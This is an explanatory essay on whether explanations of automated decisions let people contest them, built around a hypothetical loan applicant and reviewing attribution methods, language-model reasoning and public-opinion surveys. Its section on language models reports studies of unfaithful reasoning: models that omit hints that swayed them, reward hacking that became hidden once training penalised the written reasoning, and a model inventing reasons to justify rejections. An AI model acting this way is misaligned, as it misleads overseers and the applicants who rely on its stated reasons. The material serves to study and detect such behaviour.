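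Thackshanaramana argues that the type of model causes the disagreement, because trees, unlike linear models, can represent combinations of inputs. This is plausible and fits the two models in Ana's case. Both lead to a refusal, but debt accounts for 2 points under the scorecard and 8 under the newer model, which deducts points for the combination of debt and missed payments. The size of the effect is less certain, because the gap between the two averages shrank from 0.261 to 0.078 with LIME instead of SHAP. The linear model was also about three percentage points less accurate than the others on average, so the models compared were not quite equally good.

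Each explanation may still be faithful to its own model, but Ana shouldn't read "your debt counted against you" as a finding about her finances.

### Errors nearby

A person who contests a loan refusal claims that it was a mistake, whereas asking how to do better next time accepts that it was correct. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) try to specify which mistakes would oblige a lender to reverse its decision. They judge the decision by the lender's own standards, because people settle most disputes by negotiation rather than in court.

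Ana's lender wants to lend to people who will repay. If she would have repaid, the refusal was wrong by that aim, but nobody can know this when she applies. The lender therefore approves anyone whose probability of repaying is above a threshold, and this gives a second standard that Ana can hold it to:

warranted decision = approve if the true probability of repayment, given Ana's true inputs, is above the threshold

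actual decision = approve if the model's estimate, given Ana's recorded inputs, is above the threshold

If the two differ, either the model's estimate or the record is wrong, and the lender should change its decision.

Many people have hoped that explanations would expose such mistakes by conflicting with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from a set of 1,000 German credit records. They trained a decision tree with no depth limit, and it refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344. In the closest counterfactual they found, the tree approved the same person for 1,382. Refusing someone a loan but approving a slightly larger one makes little sense, so the model has evidently made a mistake.

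But the mistake may be the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal, since the applicant may be too risky at either amount. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when a counterfactual conflicts with common sense, and common sense is right, this shows only that the model decides some similar case wrongly. The same holds for anchors. When a LIME explanation conflicts with common sense, and common sense is also right, this shows only that the model's probability is off for some similar case, which may not affect any decision. In one of their counterexamples, LIME describes the model perfectly and the model gets the direction of an input's effect wrong, yet every decision about similar cases is correct. Most models make some errors, so a lender could admit to one and still stand by its refusal.

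### Evidence that could reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues think other kinds of evidence are more useful for contesting a decision. The simplest is evidence of a wrong input. If Ana can prove that her record is false and that the model would approve her on the true facts, the lender can defend its refusal only by doubting its own model. To find this out, she needs to see the data the lender used and run the model on corrected values.

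A person can also bring up facts that the model did not use. A student whose essay is flagged by a cheating detection program can show her professor earlier drafts. In Ana's case, the new fact might be a stay in hospital when a payment was due. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the lender makes the best possible use of that evidence. Real lenders may not use evidence that well, but the result is still a good reason to let applicants add information to their files.

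Their remaining kind of evidence is disagreement among models from the Rashomon set, which perform about equally well. Suppose the lender trains its model 100 times with different arbitrary settings, and all 100 versions do equally well in tests. If 70 of them refuse Ana and 30 approve her, at least 30 must be wrong about her, whichever decision is warranted. In general:

chance that a randomly chosen version is wrong about Ana ≥ the smaller of (share that approve her, share that refuse her)

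The split shows that Ana's refusal depended partly on an arbitrary setting, which is a strong reason for somebody to look at her case again. It doesn't show that she should have had the loan, because if refusing her is warranted, the 30 versions that approve her are mistaken and her lender used one of the 70 that got it right.

### Ana's second missed payment

Suppose Ana missed only one payment and her bank recorded it twice. She seems to have strong grounds for contesting the decision, because she can prove the error with a bank statement. With an income of 30, a debt of 12 and one missed payment, her corrected score under the scorecard is 50 + 30 − 12 − 10 = 58.

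| Missed payments | Scorecard | Newer model | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (as recorded) | 48 | 36 | Refuse |
| 1 (the truth) | 58 | 58 | Refuse |
| 0 | 68 | 68 | Approve |

She needs 60, so the lender can correct the record and still refuse her. The newer model gives the same result, because with one missed payment she no longer meets both conditions for the extra deduction. Ana can't know whether the error in her data changed the decision until somebody runs the model on the corrected data.

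The correction still helps her a lot. Based on her original score, she appeared to need an income of 42 under the scorecard, but she actually needs either an income of only 32 or 2 thousand less debt. She is also now close to the pass mark, where equally good models are more likely to reach different decisions about her, so she has a better argument for asking a loan officer to review her case.

She probably would not have discovered the error from an explanation, though. A feature attribution would show that missed payments lowered her score by 20 points, which looks wrong only to someone who knows that each one lowers it by ten. A counterfactual might be "you would have been approved with no missed payments", and since she did miss one, she would have no reason to object. She would have no reason to object to "an income of 42" or "no debt" either. Of the lender's four possible counterfactuals,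 only "one missed payment and an income of 32" would have made her suspicious. If the lender had sent her the record and asked whether it was right, she would have spotted the second missed payment at once.

### Grounds for a review

Huang and Grote (2026) also conclude, in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, that a counterfactual explanation may not reveal an error in a person's data. In their example, a bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on record for Aisha, a mortgage applicant. She could notice the error if the bank told her the ratio she needed and hers was already lower. But such errors are more or less random, so nobody can ensure that she receives the counterfactual that would reveal hers. Huang and Grote recommend confirming the data with her directly.

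Huang and Grote require less of the evidence used to contest a decision than Freiesleben and colleagues do. They accept evidence that is strong enough to overturn the decision, and also evidence that is only strong enough to trigger a review. By this standard, Ana's bank statement is enough, even though the review would end in another refusal. The odd counterfactual about the larger loan might be enough too.

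Counterfactuals help most in contesting discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have had an interview if he had been white, he has grounds for demanding a review whether or not the model predicted his performance correctly. The theorems of Freiesleben and colleagues don't count against this use, since they are deliberately limited to mistakes of fact and prediction. But the right counterfactual can be hard to get. Programs that look for changes a person can make will leave out race, sex and age. Testing these inputs one at a time isn't enough either, since a model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Three such inputs give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023, even if each input has only one alternative value.

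In a third case from Huang and Grote, a model rates a patient, Yaojun, as likely to suffer from chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the link is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the link probably doesn't apply to him. He can tell what to dispute from the counterfactual "if you were not vegan, you would not be at high risk", but only if he understands how diet, iron and his illness are related. Many patients would need help to make that argument.

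### What rough explanations can still do

Defenders of after-the-fact explanations can accept much of this and reply that they never expected perfection. Günther and colleagues themselves call explanations a useful heuristic for debugging and exploring data. If an explanation suggests that a model relies on snow to recognise wolves, a developer can test this, and a false alarm wastes only some time. In the German example, the counterfactual couldn't settle whether the applicant deserved the loan, but a developer who saw it would know that the model needed fixing. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks, and proposes letting developers control during training how much the explanation methods disagree. This would spare staff some confusion, although two methods can agree and still both be misleading.

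This reply is convincing for developers but much less so for Ana, who can't test her suspicions unless the lender lets her. She also has only one explanation, whereas a developer can look for patterns in thousands.

Another reply is that researchers can measure which methods are faithful and discard the bad ones. Real data include no correct explanations to compare a method's explanations with, so Katakam used artificial data with 20 inputs, of which only five or six affected the outcome. Because the formula behind the data was known, Katakam could calculate how much each input should count in each case. When the outcome depended on a weighted sum of the inputs, LIME's rank correlation with the correct answer was 0.70 and SHAP's was 0.64. When it depended on inputs multiplied together, LIME's correlation fell to 0.23 and SHAP's to 0.47. Katakam's own method did slightly better than both,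 with 0.71 and 0.53.

This is useful evidence against relying on LIME where inputs interact. However, the explanations were checked against the formula, while the methods were explaining a neural network trained on the data. On the data with multiplied inputs, the network fitted its training cases perfectly but got only 84% of new cases right, so it may have learned to use some of the irrelevant inputs. SHAP gave the irrelevant inputs about half of the credit, and part of that may have accurately described how the network worked.

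On real data, Katakam tested explanation methods indirectly, by removing the inputs that each method ranked highest, retraining the model without them and measuring how much accuracy fell. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly. Five methods scored almost the same on a dataset about incomes and another about credit card defaults. The test also averages many people's explanations into one ranking, so even a method that clearly scored best might have been wrong about some of those people.

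Thackshanaramana proposes checking individual cases by explaining the same prediction with several models and averaging the rank correlations between the explanations. When the average was above 0.7, the explanation from a further model agreed 89% of the time, compared with 34% when it was below 0.5. A lender could use this check to warn Ana that her reasons might have been different under another model, but it wouldn't show that the reasons were faithful to the model that refused her.

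### Letting people query the model

The lender could answer many of Ana's questions by letting her query the model, without using an explanation method. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying a model repeatedly because this is more reliable than using attributions. Freiesleben and colleagues would let people run the model on a limited set of alternative inputs, and Huang and Grote would let them test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. Ana could enter one missed payment and see a score of 58, then enter a debt of 10 and see that she would pass. Since she would choose the questions, the lender couldn't select only the answers that suited it.

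Queries have to be limited in number because, like explanations, they can reveal the model or other people's private information. A limit makes it more important to ask the right questions, and people may not know which facts about themselves matter. Huang and Grote therefore suggest, as Vredenburgh does, giving people case workers who know the model and have seen earlier disputes. Case workers would cost far more than an automatic letter, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is reasonable.

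## Whether a language model's stated reasons explain its decisions

Language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, can screen CVs for employers and summarise patients' notes for hospitals. If Ana's lender used one, she could question it in ordinary words. The lender would give the model her application and its lending policy and ask whether to approve her. The model might reply, "Refuse. Two missed payments suggest that she is struggling with her existing debts." Ana would find these reasons much easier to read than a table of SHAP values, but they may be no more faithful.

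### Reasons before and after the decision

A language model produces text one piece at a time. At each step, it runs billions of calculations on the text so far to get a probability for every possible next piece, and a program picks one. The model produces its stated reasons the same way it produced the word "refuse", so they are further output, whereas the scorecard's arithmetic is a record of how it reached 48.

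The lender can ask for reasons after the decision:

decision = model(file)

reasons = model(file, decision)

Or it can have the model write out its reasoning before it decides, which researchers call a chain of thought:

reasoning = model(file)

decision = model(file, reasoning)

Reasons that a model gives after a decision can't have influenced it. If an engineer changed "refuse" to "approve" before asking for reasons, the model might well produce equally fluent reasons for approving Ana. Reasoning written before the decision can influence it, and developers now train many models to reason at length because this improves their answers. But the model still has the file as input when it decides, so something in the file can affect the decision without appearing in the reasoning. Ana's first name could also have steered the reasoning towards a refusal from the start.

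*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. An explanation is incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that did not. In one example, a model has to say who is more qualified to be a nurse, a compassionate and highly intelligent man of 54 or a woman of 26 who enjoys helping people and is good at solving problems. The model answers 74% for the woman and 26% for the man. An explanation that mentioned only her problem-solving would be incomplete if the model favoured her partly because of her sex, and unsound if her problem-solving made no difference to the answer.

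### Testing with hints and changed names

Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons, so they usually test for unfaithfulness by changing the question:

1. They ask the model to decide a case and give its reasons.
2. They add a hint, or change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a name, and ask again.
3. If the decision changes, they check whether the new reasons mention the hint or the detail.

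In 2023, Miles Turpin and three colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 mentioned what had influenced their answers when they explained them. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, for instance by suggesting a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. They reviewed 426 explanations that supported the hinted answers, and only one mentioned the hint. They also used questions about social groups, and according to the summary in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models often justified a stereotyped answer without mentioning the feature that led to it.

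In 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran similar tests on models trained to reason before answering, using hints such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

Another test is to insert a mistake into the model's chain of thought. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that part. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tried this in 2023 and, according to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that faithfulness varied with the task and was often lower in larger models.

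If a language model's decision changes when the name on a CV is changed, the name may not be the cause, because the model may give different answers to the same question. Suppose an employer swaps the names on 1,000 CVs and 50 decisions change. If 40 decisions also change when the employer runs the original CVs again, the names probably account for only about ten of the 50. The employer might find that five of the 50 explanations mention the name and conclude that the explanations omit the real reason 90% of the time, even though the name had no effect in most of those cases.

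Current models can reach different decisions when rerun on the same input. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (November 2026) reported that changing demographic cues on CVs altered the shortlists about as much as an ordinary rerun did, and even less for GPT-6.1 Sol. That is mildly reassuring about bias but not about the consistency of the decisions. If a model would reject an applicant on six runs out of ten, she has good grounds for asking a person to review her application, whatever reasons the model gave.

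### Whether the reasons help people predict the model

Hints also become a less sensitive test as models improve, because fewer models follow them. The test then detects fewer unfaithful explanations, even if the models' explanations are no more faithful than before. To avoid this problem, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, and measured whether explanations did so.

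They took cases from seven datasets, including ones on heart disease, employees who might leave and people's incomes. A model gave an answer and an explanation for each case. Other language models then had to predict its answer for a similar case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

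gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts the model's decisions correctly 70% of the time without the explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. Perfectly faithful explanations would score 100%, and a negative score would mean the explanations misled the observer on balance.

All 18 models tested had gains, from 11% to 37%. In absolute terms, the explanations made predictions 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate. A model's own explanations improved predictions more than explanations by a different model that had given the same answer, even when that other model was stronger. This counts against the idea that stated reasons are only plausible stories, since any capable model could supply one. The conclusions were the same for reasoning written before the answer as for explanations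 meant for users.

But even the best explanations achieved only about a third of the possible improvement, and some made predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five of their predicting models to the wrong answer, which happened about 7% of the time with leading models and 15% with the smallest. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the four men.

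That example, which suggests that models hide social bias, wasn't typical. In the income task, changing someone's education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing their sex, race or age made hardly any difference. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the inputs that matter most. If so, Ana should be particularly careful with a model's explanation of how it used her income or debt, which are the factors she would ask about.

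These models are about a year old, and the results are averages for yes-or-no answers. A small but consistent bias would rarely change a yes to a no, so this method would mostly miss it.

### Hiring tests in which the reasons show nothing

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) tested five language models on matched job applications that differed in the applicant's sex and race. Every model estimated a higher salary for the male version, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. If a woman's estimate was $60,000, an otherwise identical man's would be roughly $590 to $1,690 higher. The models' written rationales barely differed in tone, with scores for the female and male versions mostly within 0.01 of each other on a scale from −1 to +1.

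The similar tone doesn't prove that the rationales were unfaithful, since two rationales can have the same tone and give different reasons. But a recruiter who looked for warmer or colder language would have missed the gap. An applicant would be even less likely to notice it, because she sees only her own rationale and a gap of 2% shows up only across many applications.

Asking for reasons doesn't reliably make the decisions fairer, either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs that still contained subtle signs of the applicants' backgrounds, such as languages and clubs. When the models had to give a rationale, some became less biased and others more biased.

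A model's reasoning can also stay much the same when its answer changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning a model gave when it answered the same question in opposite ways under different conditions. The reasoning for opposite answers was 96% as similar as the reasoning for matching answers, and only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed with its answer. Some models had only a handful of opposite-answer pairs, and a measure of overall similarity can miss one decisive sentence. Still, if nearly the same reasoning can precede both "approve" and "refuse", Ana can't learn much from it about why she was refused.

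### Reasons that people can check

Some stated reasons are easy to test because they name something missing. If the model's stated reason for refusing Ana is that her file contains no proof of employment, she can check whether she sent a payslip. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, studied such reasons in small, freely available models. The models chose an answer to a quiz question from several options, each with a short profile, and then named a fact as missing from one of the rejected profiles. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile did contain that fact.

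When the fact really was missing, Rastogi added it and asked the model again. In one of three versions of the experiment, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. Questions where only the named fact made the model switch to the rejected option outnumbered those where only the irrelevant sentence did by about 3.6 to 1. The other two versions showed no clear difference. The experiment used quizzes and models far weaker than the best current ones, so the 32% shouldn't be taken as an error rate for lending. But Ana's lender could use the same method, adding the missing document to see whether the decision changes before telling her that its absence was the reason.

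A lender may also use a language model only to write the letter, while the scorecard or another model makes the decision. The lender can then check the letter against the real figures. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes such checks, including whether the letter states a person's data correctly, gets the direction of each factor right, and ranks the factors correctly. More expensive models generally did better. Mistakes arose mainly when the language model followed its prior assumptions instead of the figures, or misstated facts to make a rejection look justified.

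In one set of personnel records, GPT-4o mini told employees who had outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers", and said this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role. It had replaced their true value with the one most common among accepted employees, then made up a reason to fit. Some errors were more common for particular groups. In one comparison, the letters were accurate for about a third of young employees and two thirds of older ones. Relabelling the young employees as older made no difference, so their other data must have caused the errors. None of the 19 gaps between groups occurred with the two strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, so a lender could avoid much of this by paying for a stronger model.

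Automatic checks also help when a language model explains its own recommendation. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested a system that sorts alerts about possible money laundering. The researchers removed an important piece of evidence and checked whether the explanation changed accordingly. Adding counterfactual checks raised the system's score on this test from 0.57 to 0.76. The share of its counterfactuals that actually flipped the decision rose from 41% to 58%.

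So even the improved system often proposed changes that would have made no difference. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of medical uses, warns that a model can be good at citing the facts behind its current answer and bad at identifying what would change it, or the reverse. If a language model writes that Ana would be approved with an income of 42, the lender should run her file with that income before it sends the letter.

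### Training a model to give acceptable reasons

A lender might try to improve its model's stated reasons by training the model not to write anything objectionable. Google's experience suggests that this can make the reasons less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a training run that acted directly on a model's written reasoning, and tracks how often the model got a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a program that has to pass a set of tests could recognise the tests and return the expected answers.

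*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures showing that features that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions over the course of training. Words to do with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

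In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the drop. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. But the mechanism is general, because a penalty on what a model writes rewards silence as well as better behaviour. A lender that penalised every mention of an applicant's neighbourhood might get a model that still marks people down for their neighbourhood without mentioning it, and the lender would have removed the easiest way to notice.

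Models may also come to write down less of their reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-authors had asked developers to report such changes. An organisation that keeps the written reasoning as its record of a decision could end up with a less complete record each time it upgrades its model.

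### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's calculations directly. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to an idea, such as expertise, and measure how strongly each pattern is present when the model considers a particular person. A pattern can be present without affecting anything, so they also change its strength and see whether the decision changes:

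new activations = old activations + strength × pattern

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) studied models that made hiring decisions. Changing a model's patterns for adaptability and collaboration significantly affected how likely it was to hire someone. Many other patterns were also linked to the decisions, but they differed only slightly between the people the model would hire and those it wouldn't. A developer could use such results to see which factors affect hiring in general, but they don't explain why the model rejected a particular applicant.

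In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method for tracing how patterns inside Claude 3.5 Haiku activate one another as the model produces an answer. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9 and carry the one. This correctly described how people add, but not how the model had done it.

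The researchers said at the time that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts it captured only part of the computation. They needed hours to understand a prompt of a few dozen words, whereas Ana's file might contain several pages of bank statements.

Few people can trace a model's internal workings, because this requires its weights, which many outsiders can get only if the developer publishes them. A lender that pays to use a company's model over the internet can't look inside it, and neither can its auditor unless the company agrees. For now, internal tracing is a tool for developers and researchers, who can use it to discover that a type of explanation is unreliable. Ana would need expert help both to do the tracing and to understand what it meant for her loan.

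### What the lender can truthfully tell Ana

The lender can still give her a lot of accurate information without relying on the model's stated reasons. It can show her everything about her that went into the model, including any documents that a program retrieved automatically, which would also let her find the wrongly recorded payment. It can tell her what instructions it gave the model, at least in summary if the full text would help people to game it. The instructions don't prove that the model followed them, but they would reveal a bad rule, such as an order to refuse anyone with a gap in employment.

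The lender can also tell her how the output changes when the inputs change. Because the model's answers vary, the lender should run each version of her file several times. Suppose the model refuses her in 17 of 20 runs with her actual file, and in 6 of 20 when the file shows one missed payment instead of two. The lender can truthfully write that the second missed payment made a large difference but did not make refusal certain. It could test her name or neighbourhood in the same way, although a bias as small as the one in the salary estimates would take far more than 20 runs to detect.

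Finally, it can publish measured error rates, as it could for any other model. The testing has to cover the exact language model and instructions in use, since a supplier's update could change the results.

The lender could also include the model's own reasons, provided it labels them as generated text that may be incomplete or wrong. They might help Ana decide what to check. But the lender shouldn't tell her "we refused you because of your missed payments" without testing that explanation. Untested reasons may not satisfy European law, which requires an account of the procedure and principles actually applied, or American law, which requires the specific reasons for a refusal of credit.

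The lender could avoid much of the difficulty by using the language model only to read Ana's documents and leaving the decision to the scorecard.

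## How survey respondents rate transparency as a reason to trust AI

A lender might switch to a scorecard, or publish its model's test results, partly in the hope that people like Ana will trust it more. Researchers have used opinion polls, experiments with invented scenarios and citizens' juries to try to find out whether they would. Most people say they want explanations. But when they must choose between an explanation and a more accurate decision, they prefer the explanation in some studies and accuracy in others. Much of this conflict comes from how researchers present the choice.

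### Trust in invented scenarios

*In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) reports an experiment on how seven features of a decision process affect people's trust in it. The analysis covers 320 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who passed checks that they had read the material. Each person rated two scenarios. In one, an AI model either set a convicted person's prison sentence or helped a judge set it. In the other, it set or helped set a customer's meal plan. The prison sentence was the high-stakes decision and the meal plan the low-stakes one. The other six features also had two versions each, which made 2⁷ = 128 possible scenarios. Each scenario received five ratings, for a total of 640.

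For interpretability, the scenario included a sentence stating that anyone examining the model could, or could not, understand exactly why it made a decision. Another sentence indicated whether information about the training data, the amount of testing and the model's accuracy would be available. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "This decision-making process is trustworthy" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree).

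| Factor | Lower average trust | Higher average trust | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on training and testing | Withheld: 2.0 | Promised: 2.4 | .10 |
| Stakes | Prison sentence: 2.0 | Meal plan: 2.4 | .08 |
| Interpretability | Black box: 2.1 | Interpretable: 2.4 | .07 |
| Who trained the model | Automated process: 2.1 | Data scientists: 2.3 | .02 |
| Information on decisions about other people | Withheld: 2.2 | Promised: 2.3 | .01 |
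| Who makes the final decision | AI: 2.2 | Person: 2.3 | Below .01 |
| Information on the model's confidence | Withheld: 2.2 | Promised: 2.3 | Below .01 |

The effect size is a statistic called partial eta squared:

effect size = variation due to the factor ÷ (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

Ashoori and Weisz use a rule of thumb in which an effect size of .01 is small, .06 is medium and .14 is large. By that standard, interpretability and information on testing both had medium effects on trust, while whether a person or the AI made the final decision had no clear effect.

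In Ashoori and Weisz's study, information on training and testing had a larger effect on trustworthiness than interpretability did, although they at one point call interpretability the most important factor. It also had a larger effect on how technically competent people thought the process was (.11 compared with .07). Part of the difference in trustworthiness may come from how it was measured. One of the four statements used was that the decision maker needed more information about the model's training and testing, and people who had just read that this information would be available had an obvious reason to disagree. The competence ratings don't have that problem. These results could reassure a lender, because it can publish test results for a black box as easily as for a scorecard.

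Respondents rated interpretability about as important for meal plans as for prison sentences. One participant did see a difference, writing that "being assigned a taco when you want pizza" was nowhere near as bad as not knowing why you had received a life sentence. But the scenarios did not suggest that an interpretable model might make more mistakes, so the ratings show only that people like interpretability when they don't have to give up accuracy for it.

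### When an explanation costs accuracy

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. It first examines interpretability on its own. Participants read about uses of AI that ranged from reviewing parole to organising pictures, and rated how important it was that people could understand the AI's decisions, "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant moderately important, the average was 3.70 in a representative American sample of 258 people and 3.68 in a British one of 246. High-stakes uses scored about 1.5 points higher than low-stakes ones.

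An earlier study of 170 Americans found that they considered interpretability about equally important whether the AI made the decision or only recommended one. Their view is closer to the newer European laws than to the GDPR, because the newer laws also cover decisions in which a person takes part.

Parole and photo albums differ in many ways besides the stakes, so Nussberger and colleagues next varied the stakes and scarcity within each of five uses of AI. In one, the AI allocated a plentiful or scarce vaccine against a mild or deadly flu. The others were sending help after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and giving spare seats to standby passengers. The 84 participants rated an explanation 0.85 points more important when the stakes were high and 0.49 points more important when resources were scarce. A loan is a similar case, because the lender controls access to something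 people want and can't all have.

The last three studies added accuracy as a factor. In Study 3A, 261 people rated the importance of explanations for four models, which were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but the average never dropped below 3.72. Participants did not have to choose between accuracy and explainability, however, since the more accurate models could be just as explainable as the others.

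In Study 3B, 112 people had to trade accuracy against explainability. They placed a marker on a slider that ran from a "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" AI to a "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable" one. Nussberger and colleagues scored the midpoint as zero and the accurate side as negative. The average was −0.36, so people leaned towards accuracy. They leaned further that way when the stakes were high (by 0.42) and when the resource was scarce (by 0.30).

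People in Study 3B saw every combination of stakes and scarcity, which may have drawn their attention to the differences. Study 3C therefore showed each person only one combination. Its 1,344 participants were representative of the American population by age, sex and race. The average was −0.32, close to the earlier result, but the shifts for stakes and scarcity shrank to 0.28 and 0.15. Nussberger and colleagues describe these effects as extremely small.

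So people are slightly more willing to give up an explanation for accuracy in the same conditions in which they most want one. Both can be true because, when more depends on a decision, people have more reason to want it both explained and right. A rating of how much they want one doesn't measure how they rank it against the other.

The preference for accuracy was also mild. The published statistics for Study 3C imply that the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many respondents probably favored explanation. The slider may have exaggerated the preference, because hardly anybody would want an AI that is "not at all accurate", however well they understood it. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, and that the word "mistakes" may have made accuracy sound more valuable.

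### A survey in which people could choose a human

British respondents seem at first to have given the opposite answer. For the Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), two British research institutes told people that many AI systems aim to be faster and more accurate than humans, but that it may not always be possible to explain their decisions. People then chose one of four statements:

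| Statement, in brief | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| The most accurate decision matters more than an explanation | 10% |
| Sometimes give an explanation, even if it makes the decision less accurate | 26% |
| Always give an explanation, even if it makes all decisions less accurate | 22% |
| Humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them | 31% |

The remaining 11% or so didn't know or preferred not to answer.

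The institutes repeated the question in late 2024. NatCen, which carried out the fieldwork, reports in *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* that 3,513 of the 5,650 people invited from a randomly recruited panel took part. The survey report, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*, concludes that the public has "a strong preference for explanations over accuracy". Only 8% put accuracy first, while 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision and 37% thought humans should make the decisions.

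These can't be three separate groups, because 8 + 62 + 37 = 107 and each person could choose only one statement. The 62% must therefore include the 37% who wanted humans to decide. The other 25% presumably chose "always give an explanation", which leaves about 30% for "sometimes" and "don't know". In the first survey, the equivalent of the 62% was 22% + 31% = 53%. (NatCen's summary gives 31% instead of 37% for the human option. That is the figure from the first survey, so it may be a slip.)

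The headline figure overstates how many people would trade accuracy for explanation. About a quarter of respondents said they would always accept less accurate AI decisions in return for an explanation. A larger group, 37%, rejected AI decisions altogether, and we don't know whether they would choose accuracy or explanation if an AI were going to decide anyway.

We can roughly compare the other three statements by leaving out the human option. In the first survey, 58% of people chose one of these three. Of them, about 17% put accuracy first, 45% wanted an explanation sometimes and 38% always wanted one. Accuracy is still the least popular answer, although the people who wanted humans to decide might have split differently among the three. The wording also works against accuracy, because someone who would choose the more accurate system in nine cases out of ten but want an explanation in the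 tenth fits the second statement best.

Answers differed by age in both surveys. In the second, "sometimes" was the most common answer among people aged 18 to 34, while those aged 55 and over most often wanted humans to decide.

### Juries and permits

Most survey respondents answer within minutes, about systems they may never have considered. For *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) instead organised two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members of the public who met for five days. The jurors compared three AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability in four scenarios, and voted for the one they preferred in each.

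The jurors favoured accuracy in the two health care scenarios, but valued explainability at least as much in the other two. Those who argued for accuracy pointed to the effects of a decision on individuals and society, and to more efficient services. Those who argued for explainability said it would help people learn how to improve their prospects and make it easier to find and correct a system's biases.

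The argument about improving one's prospects helps explain the split. A patient with a suspected tumour mainly needs the right diagnosis and may be able to do little with an explanation, whereas Ana can act on one by paying off a debt and applying again. Thirty-six jurors are too few to estimate what share of the public would agree, but their reasons are more informative than multiple-choice survey answers.

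The split doesn't hold for every decision outside health care. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* describes an experiment in which Laszlo Horvath and colleagues asked 2,143 people in the UK about AI systems for processing immigration visas and parking permits. Greater transparency and a way to appeal each made people more willing to accept a system and more likely to think it fair. But a system's accuracy and cost influenced them more than transparency or human involvement did. People also preferred less human input in the parking scenarios when it would have given officials a lot of discretion.

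### Why the answers differ

| Study | What people compared | Could they choose a human instead? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nussberger and colleagues, Studies 3B and 3C | Any balance between complete accuracy and complete explainability | No | Mild preference for accuracy |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, second survey | General statements about "less accurate" decisions | Yes | 8% put accuracy first |
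| van der Veer and colleagues | Three systems in each of four scenarios | No | Accuracy preferred in health care only |
| University of Exeter | Systems that differed in several features | In part, as a matter of degree | Accuracy and cost mattered more than transparency |

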